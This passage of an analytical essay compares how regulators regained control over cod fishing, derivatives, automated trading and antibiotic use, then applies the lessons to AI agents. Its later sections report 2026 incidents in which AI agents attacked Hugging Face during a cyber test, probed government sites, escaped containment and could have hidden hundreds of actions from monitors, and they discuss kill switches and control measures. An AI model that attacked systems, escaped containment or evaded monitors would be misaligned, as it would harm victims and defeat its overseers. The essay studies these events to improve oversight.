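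The regulator's measurements of the cod stock were wrong. Scientists estimated it partly from how much trawlers caught per hour, which stayed high because crews were good at finding the remaining shoals. Inshore fishermen with fixed nets, who had to wait for the cod to come to them, complained from the mid-1980s that fewer were coming. In 1989, government scientists concluded that they had overestimated the stock and advised a quota of about 125,000 tonnes. The minister, who feared for jobs in fishing towns, set it at 235,000. The government closed the fishery in July 1992, and about 30,000 people lost their work.

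Northern cod kept declining after the fishery closed in 1992. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) dates the stock's lowest point to 1995. It estimates that natural mortality (deaths from causes other than fishing) among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992–94. These are exponential rates, so the share of these cod that would survive a year without fishing fell from at least 67 per cent to 8 per cent (e^(−2.5)).

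The waters were extremely cold at the time, and capelin, the small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have never returned to their earlier numbers. Scientists still disagree about how much of the disaster was due to fishing. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing caused it, and unreported catches can look like natural deaths in the statistics. Fisheries and Oceans Canada blames both the cold and overfishing.

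Fishing has killed less than 5 per cent of these older fish a year since 2004, yet the government lifted the moratorium only in 2024, after 32 years. The spawning stock at the start of 2026 was an estimated 542,000 tonnes, with a plausible range of 423,000 to 696,000. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates a 70 per cent chance that the stock is in its "Healthy Zone". Crews reported catching 28,245 tonnes in 2025, which is 3.5 per cent of the 1968 peak.

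The label "healthy" is somewhat suspect, because the government has also lowered the limit used to define the zones. A stock below that limit counts as critically small. In 2018, the government's scientists put the stock at 315,000 tonnes, or 37 per cent of the limit, which implies a limit of about 850,000 tonnes. The 2026 stock is 2.28 times the limit, so the limit must now be about 238,000 tonnes. Under the old limit, the 2026 stock would be at 64 per cent and still count as critically small. This comparison is rough, because the scientists have also changed their model.

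*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, from the campaign group Oceana Canada, goes too far in arguing that the new status comes largely from such revisions and not from a meaningful increase in fish. The official estimates rise from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026, and even the lower end of the 2026 range is well above the 2024 estimate. But the official scientists also warn that each assessment has tended to improve the stock's apparent status by more than the amount of fish justifies. This is the problem with judging control by goals that the regulator can reset, because the regulator could meet every target for northern cod without the stock ever returning to its 1960s level.

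The closure stopped the fishing at once, but the stock kept declining for three more years. It has since partly recovered, and the government can steer the fishery again, within limits. If crews took twice the 42,867 tonnes authorised for 2025–26, the stock would have a 53 per cent chance of shrinking by 2029, compared with 21 per cent if they took nothing. The stock might shrink even without fishing, which suggests how much it now depends on capelin and sea temperature.

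### Over-the-counter derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Two parties agree an over-the-counter derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange. Statisticians usually measure the market by notional value, the sum on which the parties calculate their payments, which greatly exceeds what the contracts are worth. For example, a swap of interest payments on €100 million might be worth €2 million to one side.

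The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, began collecting figures on these fast-growing markets because they lacked transparency. It counted about $72 trillion of notional value in mid-1998. The total reached $197.1 trillion by the end of 2003, as *Risk* magazine reported in *Notional outstanding OTC contracts near $200 trillion*, and about $680 trillion by mid-2008, doubling roughly every three years.

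US authorities had plenty of warning about privately traded derivatives. In 1994, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the sudden failure of one large dealer could spread to others and end in a public bailout. In May 1998, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a paper on whether the market needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the stock market regulator objected the same day. Congress barred her agency for several months from acting, and in December 2000 it excluded most of these contracts from regulation.

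This part of the lag was deliberate. Born's opponents argued that professional investors could look after themselves and that legal uncertainty would drive the business to London. Their arguments were not obviously wrong, because the market had come through several shocks without a general collapse.

In September 2008, the insurer AIG could not meet demands for collateral on credit default swaps, contracts in which it had promised to pay if borrowers defaulted. The US government eventually committed about $182 billion to support the company. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the 2000 law "a key turning point" toward the crisis, though four of its ten members dissented from the report.

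Governments responded mainly with central clearing. A clearing house stands between the two parties to a contract, so each deals only with the clearing house and must post collateral with it. Suppose bank A owes B €100 million, B owes C €100 million, and C owes A €90 million. These debts total €290 million, and the failure of one bank may cause the next to fail. With clearing, A owes the clearing house €10 million, the clearing house owes C €10 million, and B neither owes nor is owed anything.

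The remedy already existed, as the London clearing house LCH had cleared swaps between banks since 1999. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, LCH wound up Lehman's $9 trillion portfolio of swaps within weeks, without loss to the other members. A year later, the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that all standardised contracts should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. The first US requirement took effect in March 2013, almost 15 years after Born's paper, and the first European one in 2016.

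By mid-2018, banks cleared about 76 per cent of interest rate derivatives, according to the BIS. Credit default swaps changed more. Iñaki Aldasoro and Torsten Ehlers of the BIS reported in 2018 that the notional value of these swaps had fallen from $61.2 trillion at the end of 2007 to $9.4 trillion ten years later, and that clearing houses handled 55 per cent of it, up from almost none before the crisis. Part of that fall is bookkeeping, since dealers cancelled contracts that offset one another. Foreign exchange derivatives remain largely uncleared. They totalled $155 trillion in mid-2025, according to the BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025*, although $100 trillion of that is in forwards and swaps that end within a year.

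The reform did not shrink the market. ISDA, the industry's trade body, reports in *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) that notional value grew by 20.7 per cent in the year to the end of 2025, partly because more dealers now submit figures. It puts the market's gross value at $22.8 trillion, or 2.7 per cent of notional, which implies a notional value of about $840 trillion, well above the 2008 level.

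So governments steered this system without halting or restoring it. The number of contracts keeps growing, but most interest rate contracts now pass through clearing houses, which count them and collect collateral. As a result, a few clearing houses have become so important that the failure of one might be worse than the failure of a bank.

### Automated share trading

Between January 2005 and October 2009, the New York Stock Exchange cut the average time it took to execute a small order that could trade immediately from 10.1 seconds to 0.7, while its share of trading in the companies listed on it fell from 79 to 25 per cent as business moved to competing electronic markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, published these figures in January 2010 in a paper that asked whether its rules still suited the market. The paper also cited estimates that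 high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, accounted for at least half of trading volume.

After the crash of October 1987, US exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that pause trading after a large fall. By 2010, the lowest trigger was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index. On 6 May 2010, the index fell by more than 9 per cent, most of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. The circuit breakers did not pause trading, because their designers had slower crashes in mind.

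The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. An investment company was using a program to sell 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

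At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the futures price began to recover. But computers kept trading individual shares at absurd prices, including one cent and $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices had been at least 60 per cent too high or too low.

Experts still disagree about what caused the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that high-frequency traders did not trigger it. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in 2016 to manipulating the same futures market with orders he never meant to fill, though few experts think he could have caused the crash alone. The pause did not depend on knowing the cause. People can stop a system without understanding what went wrong, though it is harder to steer one that way.

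On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's share that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013, exchanges replaced this rule with price bands around the average price of the last five minutes, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies. They also lowered the triggers for market-wide trading halts to falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent. Better measurement took much longer. In May 2010 the SEC proposed a single database of all orders, but firms began reporting to it only in 2020.

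### Do circuit breakers work?

Trading pauses reliably stop trading, but it is less clear that they calm the market. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath compared paused and unpaused shares on the Nasdaq exchange in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019). Pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices were both higher afterwards.

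The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when they set off 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to SEC staff. Many of the 471 were funds that hold baskets of shares. With some of those shares paused too, traders could not work out what the funds were worth, so one pause made the next more likely. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the market-wide circuit breaker halted trading on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that it had performed as intended. That may be right, but the group was judging its own industry's safeguard, and we can't know how the market would have behaved on those days without it.

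Trading halts worked much worse in China. In January 2016, its exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on the first day and again on the fourth, and the regulator then abandoned the rule. Because the two triggers were so close together, traders had good reason to sell as the market neared a 5 per cent fall, before they lost the chance. Economists call this the magnet effect. The US triggers are further apart, and studies of March 2020 found little sign of the effect there.

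Circuit breakers also do not reverse the trend toward computer trading. Regulators stopped one kind of sudden fall, and prices recovered within the hour on 6 May, but computers do at least as much of the trading as before. No regulator tried to restore the market of 2005, and few investors would want to pay its higher trading costs.

### Antibiotic resistance in Finland and Britain

Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin would produce resistant bacteria. Doctors still prescribed more antibiotics every decade, because each prescription helped the patient or at least did little harm.

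Finnish doctors prescribed more and more erythromycin and related drugs, called macrolides, during the 1980s. Around 1990, microbiologists noticed a steep rise in resistance among group A streptococci, the bacteria behind many sore throats. The health authorities advised doctors to prescribe fewer macrolides. Helena Seppälä and colleagues reported the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (1997). Macrolide use fell by about 43 per cent, from 2.40 daily doses per 1,000 people in 1991 to 1.38 in 1992, and stayed low. The share of the bacteria that were resistant fell from 16.5 per cent in 1992 to 8.6 per cent in 1996.

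In Britain, a much larger cut had no such effect. In 1995, the authorities restricted co-trimoxazole, a drug that contains a sulphonamide, because of rare but serious side effects. Virve Enne and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* (2001) that sulphonamide prescriptions fell 98 per cent, from 320,000 in 1991 to 7,000 in 1999. The share of *E. coli* at a London hospital that was resistant to sulphonamides was 39.7 per cent in 1991 and 46.0 per cent in 1999. With about 350 samples in each year, the increase could be due to chance, but a large fall would have been visible.

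A simple model shows how both results are possible. If p is the resistant share, the odds of resistance are p/(1 − p), and they change according to

d/dt ln(p/(1 − p)) = b·u − c

Here u is the use of the drug, b is how strongly that use favours resistant bacteria, and c is how strongly resistance disadvantages them. A bacterium that uses energy to resist a drug may grow more slowly than its rivals when the drug is absent. Resistance declines when b·u is smaller than c. In Finland, the log odds of resistance fell by 0.74 in four years, or about 0.19 a year. At that rate, the resistant share would have taken another 12 years to fall from 8.6 to 1 per cent.

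If c is zero, ending all use stops resistance from rising but doesn't reduce it. This seems to have been roughly the case for the British bacteria. Many carried the resistance gene on plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass to one another, and the same plasmids often held genes against other antibiotics that doctors still prescribed. Each of those drugs adds a term b·u to the equation, so the plasmid could keep spreading even though hardly anyone took sulphonamides. In later laboratory work, Enne and colleagues found that one such plasmid made its host grow slightly better without any drug, which would make c negative.

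The two studies concern different bacteria, drugs and countries, so they are not a controlled comparison. Strains of streptococci also come and go for reasons other than drug use, and Seppälä and colleagues had no comparison population in which doctors kept prescribing as before. Still, the British result shows that removing a cause does not always remove its effect. A large enough cut in nutrients may restore a lake with hysteresis, but the British authorities had no further cuts to make in the use of the drug itself.

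### What separates the cases

In the table, the lag is the time from a specific warning to a binding rule or official action. A different starting date would change the figures. For example, the lag in share trading was about five years if counted from when execution speeds rose.

| Case | Lag | Substitute | Few producers | Measurable quantity | Way back survived | Crisis came first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
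| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 13 years to the treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slow | Partly | Halted, restoration under way |
| Northern cod | 3 years | Partly: crab and shrimp | No | Poorly | Partly | Yes | Halted late, partly restored |
| Derivatives | 15 years | Yes: clearing | Yes: large dealers | Yes | Yes: clearing houses | Yes | Steered |
| Automated trading | 5 weeks from the crash | Not needed for a pause | Few exchanges, many traders | Yes: prices | Nobody tried | Yes | Sudden falls halted |
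| Erythromycin, Finland | About 2 years | Yes: penicillin | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly restored |
| Sulphonamides, Britain | No rule aimed at resistance | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Not restored |

Recovery depended little on the length of the lag and much more on how much the system lost during it that could not be quickly replaced. Canada closed the cod fishery three years after its scientists revised their estimate, and the stock was still recovering three decades later. The clearing rules came 15 years after Born's paper but still moved most of the interest rate market into clearing houses. Bankers could sign new contracts through a clearing house within a day, while cod take several years to mature.

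Whether a restriction is politically acceptable seems to depend on whether there are substitutes. Refrigerators could run on other gases, and Finnish doctors could treat a sore throat with penicillin, to which group A streptococci have remained susceptible. Fishing towns had no such substitute in 1989, which helps explain the minister's quota, although many of them later made a living from crab and shrimp. But Britain had good substitutes for sulphonamides, and resistance to them persisted. A substitute makes it easier to remove the cause, but that helps only if the system then returns to its earlier state on its own.

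When a few companies dominate an industry, control can be easier or harder to regain. DuPont's size made the CFC phase-out easier to organise once the company wanted it. In derivatives, the dominance of a few large dealers made them an effective lobby against rules until 2008.

Measurement mattered most in Canada's fishery, where it failed. The government had the legal power to cut the catch throughout the 1980s but relied on a figure that stayed high while the fish disappeared. In the ozone case, scientists could measure the chemicals wherever they were released, so a country could not hide a large breach for long.

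In cod fishing, derivatives and share trading, no one acted until there was a collapse. The ozone case is harder to classify. Governments signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before Farman and his colleagues published their discovery, but the treaty did not limit CFCs. Finland is the clearest exception. Its doctors cut their prescriptions because laboratories had reported a rising percentage. The cut did patients little harm, which may be why the reported figures were enough to prompt it.

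These cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate. They are well documented because somebody noticed a problem and responded, so systems that drifted away unnoticed could not be included. Even if three of five randomly chosen cases had succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. With six rows and five possible explanations, a pattern in the table could also appear by chance.

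### Where learning agents differ

Companies sought exemptions from the CFC treaty and some cheated, but the gas itself behaved the same way after the treaty as before. Purchasing agents can change their behaviour in response to restrictions, and so can the firms that own them. Agents are also harder to replace. Any gas that cools a refrigerator safely can replace a CFC, but if the aim is to bring back human decisions, the only real substitute for an agent is a person, who is slower and costs more.

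Cod breed on their own, so once crews stopped fishing, the stock needed only time, food and tolerable water to recover, though it needed a lot of all three. By contrast, buyers who have lost their skills will not regain them when a regulator stops the agents unless somebody also gives the buyers work to practise on.

Derivatives are a closer comparison, since bankers adapt to rules as cleverly as anyone. But the terms of a derivatives contract stay fixed once it is signed, so a clearing house can calculate its value every evening and ask for matching collateral. Nobody can calculate what an agent will do next month in the same way, because it may have learned something by then.

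Circuit breakers are the least suited to gradual loss of control. Investors lose little if they cannot trade for 15 minutes, but a country whose agents order its food could not stop them for long. More importantly, a breaker responds to rapid change. A share that fell by 1 per cent every five minutes would never leave a 5 per cent band around its recent average, yet it would lose 54 per cent of its value in a trading day of six and a half hours. The eleven extensions of the purchasing agents' authority would not trigger a similar breaker either.

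Of the five systems, only bacteria adapt by themselves, but they do so without foresight, through mutation, gene exchange and selection. Resistance sometimes slows their growth, and the Finnish recovery probably depended on that. An agent that has learned to get around a rule may not be hindered at all by remembering how. It would then resemble the British *E. coli*, and the workaround might persist after a regulator removed the original incentive. The agent's developer can also copy the workaround to thousands of other agents in an afternoon.

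## What could bring AI agents back under control after the rules have fallen behind?

If a workaround can spread to thousands of agents in an afternoon, regaining control depends heavily on who can switch the agents off and how soon those people notice a problem. OpenAI had to stop its own systems several times in 2026.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack, and a few days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to the Russian magazine Профиль (*OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*). The July and August dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

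| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| 28 August | OpenAI ends the hold on that run |
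| 20 September | A research model gets limited internet access, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Reports differ on what prompted the September pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, wrote that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) cites an incident report in which OpenAI links the pause to the escape on 20 September. That account is consistent with OpenAI's statement, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, that training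 resumed 11 days after the pause began.

OpenAI shelved a new AI model after internal safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI later said it wanted more time to meet its safety criteria, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas*, 2026).

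OpenAI could halt these systems because it ran them itself and needed nobody else's agreement. But it didn't find that its agents were probably behind the July attack until nine days after the attack began, and by then the victim had already gone public. TechSpot also reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in September, although the company says it contained the incident.

OpenAI has since tried to react faster, and now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

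These deadlines help only if the monitors detect a problem. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this when The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* in October 2026. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

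The pauses therefore show that a single owner can stop its own system for days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence about gradual loss of control, because OpenAI was responding to break-ins and escapes. Nothing in the purchasing market would have prompted a similar response, since each extension of the agents' authority was legal and useful.

### When nobody owns the whole system

The purchasing agents also belong to thousands of firms. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, examines how control changes with ownership. An organisation that governs every agent can stop them all. If several organisations share a marketplace with agreed rules, each governs its own agents, but the marketplace can check identities, keep common records and suspend trading. In an open environment,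 agents deal with strangers and no central authority sets the rules.

In an open environment, control is divided roughly like this:

| Who can act | What they can do | Where their reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation that deploys an agent | Cap its spending, actions and tools, and restrict whom it deals with | At its own agents |
| Organisations that volunteer | Adopt common identity standards and share reports of incidents | At those who join |
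| No existing party | Give every agent a reliable identity, watch the whole population, or halt and reverse actions across platforms | This would need funding, common standards or government action |

Even finding the owners can be difficult. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If those people owned all the agents, each would have about 88 on average. A regulator that ordered every owner to stop might not know how to contact most of them.

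Reid and colleagues point out that the parts of a wider off-switch already exist. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, software registries can withdraw a faulty program, and cybersecurity teams know how to coordinate a response. But no standards body has brought the operators together to combine these parts. It is also unclear whether the law would protect an operator that triggered a general halt. If a marketplace stopped thousands of food orders because of a suspected failure elsewhere, its customers might sue for the spoiled food.

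Much of this problem has not yet arisen. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connect agents across business functions on purpose, and most of their customer-facing agents have narrow tasks. Nobody has yet observed agents taking over an open environment's shared infrastructure on a large scale. Evidence for the worst failures is therefore limited, but companies and governments can still build common controls before many businesses come to depend on operating without them.

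### Six measures

The following table compares six measures that could help. The times are rough judgements, because most of these measures have no close precedent.

| Measure | Main effect | Time to take effect | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Slows or halts further drift | Days for one company, probably years for a law | AI companies and people who would have benefited sooner |
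| Measuring who decides | None alone, but steering depends on it | A year or more to reveal a trend | Firms that must report and agencies that check |
| Automatic limits | Halt | Seconds to weeks once in force | Firms whose agents stop |
| Keeping people in practice | Makes restoration possible | Months to years | Employers |
| Control handoff | Keeps steering possible | Weeks or months for one owner, longer for many | Operators, who must run two controls for a while |
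| International coordination | Halts or steers across borders | Years | Countries and companies that give up a lead |

### Slowing development

In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons are that AI increasingly helps build its own successors, which could speed up progress further, and that a more capable system that behaved like the agents in the July attack could do far more damage. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers still have much to learn from current models.

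On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

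Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on future models, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

A waiting period before each new generation of models slows growth for as long as it applies, whereas a single delay only postpones it. Suppose the purchasing agents' workload doubles every four months because the models keep improving, and the rules are 24 months behind. The workload is then 64 times what the rules were written for. A single six-week delay would reduce this to about 50 times, but growth would then resume at the same rate. Now suppose developers release a new generation every six months, and a mandatory wait adds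 three months to each cycle. If each generation still improves by the same amount, the doubling time rises from four months to six. With the same 24-month lag, the workload would eventually be 16 times what the rules were written for.

The waiting period thus helps more because it lowers the growth rate, one of the two quantities in the aτ limit on delayed correction. But the gain would disappear if companies used the wait to do work they would otherwise have done afterwards. By the same calculation, Anthropic's own 14-day period would lengthen the doubling time from 4 months to only about 4.3 months.

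There are serious objections to slowing down. Condon reports that President Trump says the United States won't be "putting on brakes" because it is far ahead of China. If one country slowed down and others didn't, that might affect who leads more than how fast AI improves worldwide. Competitors in the same country may not wait either. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

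Others think the proposals are too weak. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sets an example of good practice while encouraging its rivals to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). On this view, safety practices that are better but still badly inadequate don't make up for a faster race.

A company can also keep training but hold back releases. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival developer, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities. Withholding a model would slow the drift in the purchasing market by keeping the model out of it, but the developer could still use the model to build the next one. According to Exame, Anthropic told reporters that keeping a system inside the company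 does not remove the risk.

### Measuring who decides

Slowing down gives regulators time, but they also need to know how to use it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. For culture and politics, they suggest tracking how much widely read or watched material comes from AI and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

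Existing tests of AI systems mostly examine what a model can do and whether it behaves safely. Moon and Boudreaux recommend also testing whether using a system leaves fewer people in the groups that can settle a decision, or lets the system choose which options people see. Standards bodies could then treat the make-up of these groups as one dimension of AI risk, alongside reliability and security.

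Such figures are easy to collect badly. A purchasing firm could report that a manager made every decision just because a manager signed every order. The regulator could instead pick contracts at random and ask the manager to explain, without help from the agent, why the firm chose that supplier. If 30 of 100 managers could explain their contract one year and 20 of 100 the next, the fall could easily be due to chance. If the regulator checked 400 contracts each year and found the same percentages, chance alone would be unlikely to produce that fall.

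The ozone and cod cases support the case for measurement, but nobody has shown that these measures would give enough warning of disempowerment. Even good figures would achieve little unless an authority were required to act on them. Firms would also learn what inspectors ask and might have their agents write a short explanation for managers to memorise.

AI companies need outside scrutiny too. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four independent evaluators access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood had already found suggest that outsiders can find problems a company misses. But one of the four, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or commercial reasons, as Inc. Russia reports.

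### Limits that trigger automatically

Authorities can make a measurement harder to ignore by deciding in advance what action it will trigger. OpenAI's 30-minute rule does this on a small scale by requiring staff who remain unsure to stop the activity. Reid and colleagues suggest hard limits on how fast an agent may act, how much it may spend in total and how often it may use its tools. For markets, they suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting action, and circuit breakers at several levels.

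The levels matter because false alarms add up. Suppose a market has 5,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day. If an alarm stops only the agent concerned, each agent stops needlessly about once every three years, which most firms could probably accept. But the whole market has about five false alarms a day, so if any of them could stop all trading, trading would stop almost every day.

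A limit has to count every change since a fixed date to catch gradual change, because recent changes always look small. The purchasing regulator could have frozen an agent's authority after three extensions until someone reviewed them together. Agents received about one extension a month from February, so the freeze would have come in April, when many firms still had their buyers. However, firms could get around the rule by presenting five extensions as one software update, so the regulator would also need to limit the agents' total authority.

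Moon and Boudreaux propose a minimum human presence in groups that make high-stakes decisions, such as those about military force or critical infrastructure. A grid operator might require two engineers to agree before software cuts off a city's power. Either engineer could then veto the shutoff, but the rule would offer little protection if they approved every request within seconds.

Limits on AI may need constant defence. Kulveit and colleagues expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value is lost by keeping a limit, the more people gain by getting around it. Monitoring also costs money, even when it raises no alarm. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, according to Help Net Security.

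Stock market circuit breakers are the best evidence that automatic limits can halt a system, but they protect against sudden falls rather than gradual change. A limit may also fail when someone needs it, as OpenAI's kill switch did. Governments can weaken a limit before it takes effect, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

### Keeping people in practice

If the agents are halted, the firms have to rely on whatever skills they still have. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. This would show whether those skills are enough, and it would cost less than permanent human control. Suppose a firm spends €10 million a year on supplies, and its agents save 5 per cent of that, or €500,000. The firm would lose about €9,600 in savings if people did all the purchasing for one week a year, compared with €100,000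 if they did a fifth of it all year.

The firm would also have to pay trained buyers during the other 51 weeks, which could cost much more than the lost savings. The firm could give them related work, such as visiting suppliers or investigating bad contracts. Firms could share a reserve of buyers, as long as they didn't all need it in the same week.

That condition matters because a test in a single firm is too easy. The firm's suppliers would still use agents, and its buyers could ask colleagues elsewhere for help. A realistic test would involve a whole region or industry, including the banks and delivery companies it relies on. It should also come with little notice, or firms would stock up beforehand.

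It is plausible that practice preserves skill, but the evidence is limited. The model behind the enrichment paradox predicts it, and the colonoscopy study suggests that experts can lose some skill within months of getting AI help. Nobody has tested whether one week of practice a year would be enough for a purchasing department, let alone a government.

Competition is the greatest threat to this measure, since each firm saves money by cancelling its exercises and hoping to hire other firms' buyers in an emergency. A law could require every firm to take part. Alternatively, the public could pay. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors. But the government might cut the subsidy in any year without a crisis.

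Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. A delegate might read every contract for a small supplier that can't afford a lawyer. Delegates could help people steer the system, but they wouldn't keep people in practice at doing such work themselves. The supplier would also need some way to tell whether its delegate still served its interests.

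### Replacing a control before it fails

Even people with the right skills need a control that works. Han and Boyle describe a control handoff, in which the operator tests a new means of intervention before the old one stops working. The test has to include agents already in the middle of a job.

Reid and colleagues give an example that shows why. A company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, and the agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days. The company then realises it meant $10,000 and changes the limit in its system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it doesn't learn of the change and closes the deal above the new limit.

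The marketplace could have made the agent confirm its authority immediately before signing, or given both companies a cooling-off period in which to cancel. Another option is a permit that expires. If an agent signs 20 contracts a day and its permit lasts 90 days, it might sign 1,800 contracts after the company decides to stop it. With a one-day permit, it could sign at most 20. Short permits are less suitable for agents that run for months, because each renewal can interrupt their work and the renewal service can fail.

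OpenAI's September pause provides some indirect evidence. Before resuming training, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Testing and repair took at most 11 days, with one owner and training already stopped. However, this was a repair after a failure. A true handoff would have happened before 20 September, while training continued.

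In a market with thousands of owners, the old control would have to stay in place until the slowest firm had switched. Some firms would probably ask for more time, and competitors that had already switched would then question why they had hurried. The handoff could also fail if there were a way around the new control that nobody knew about. Tests reduce that risk but can't rule it out, especially if the agents keep learning afterwards.

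### Coordinating between countries

A country that introduces these measures alone may lose business to others. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Even the first step needs government help, because some forms of coordination between competing companies are legally difficult.

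In September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, Condon reports. The agreement could help both countries notice a problem, but it doesn't oblige either of them to act on one.

The two sides also disagree about what a slowdown would be for. Amodei wants to ensure that China doesn't overtake the United States and its allies during a slowdown, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. Americans may fear that a rival would use a pause to catch up, while China has little reason to accept an agreement that keeps it permanently behind.

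The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can agree to limit a profitable technology. But substitutes were available for the chemicals it restricted, and scientists could detect violations by measuring the air. Other countries may not learn that an AI company has trained a model until the company uses it. Independent evaluators with permanent access could make it easier to check whether countries were keeping their promises, but governments would have to let them into some of their most valuable companies. A treaty might therefore begin with a narrower aim, such as a shared procedure for stopping agents that operate across borders.

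### What the measures could cost

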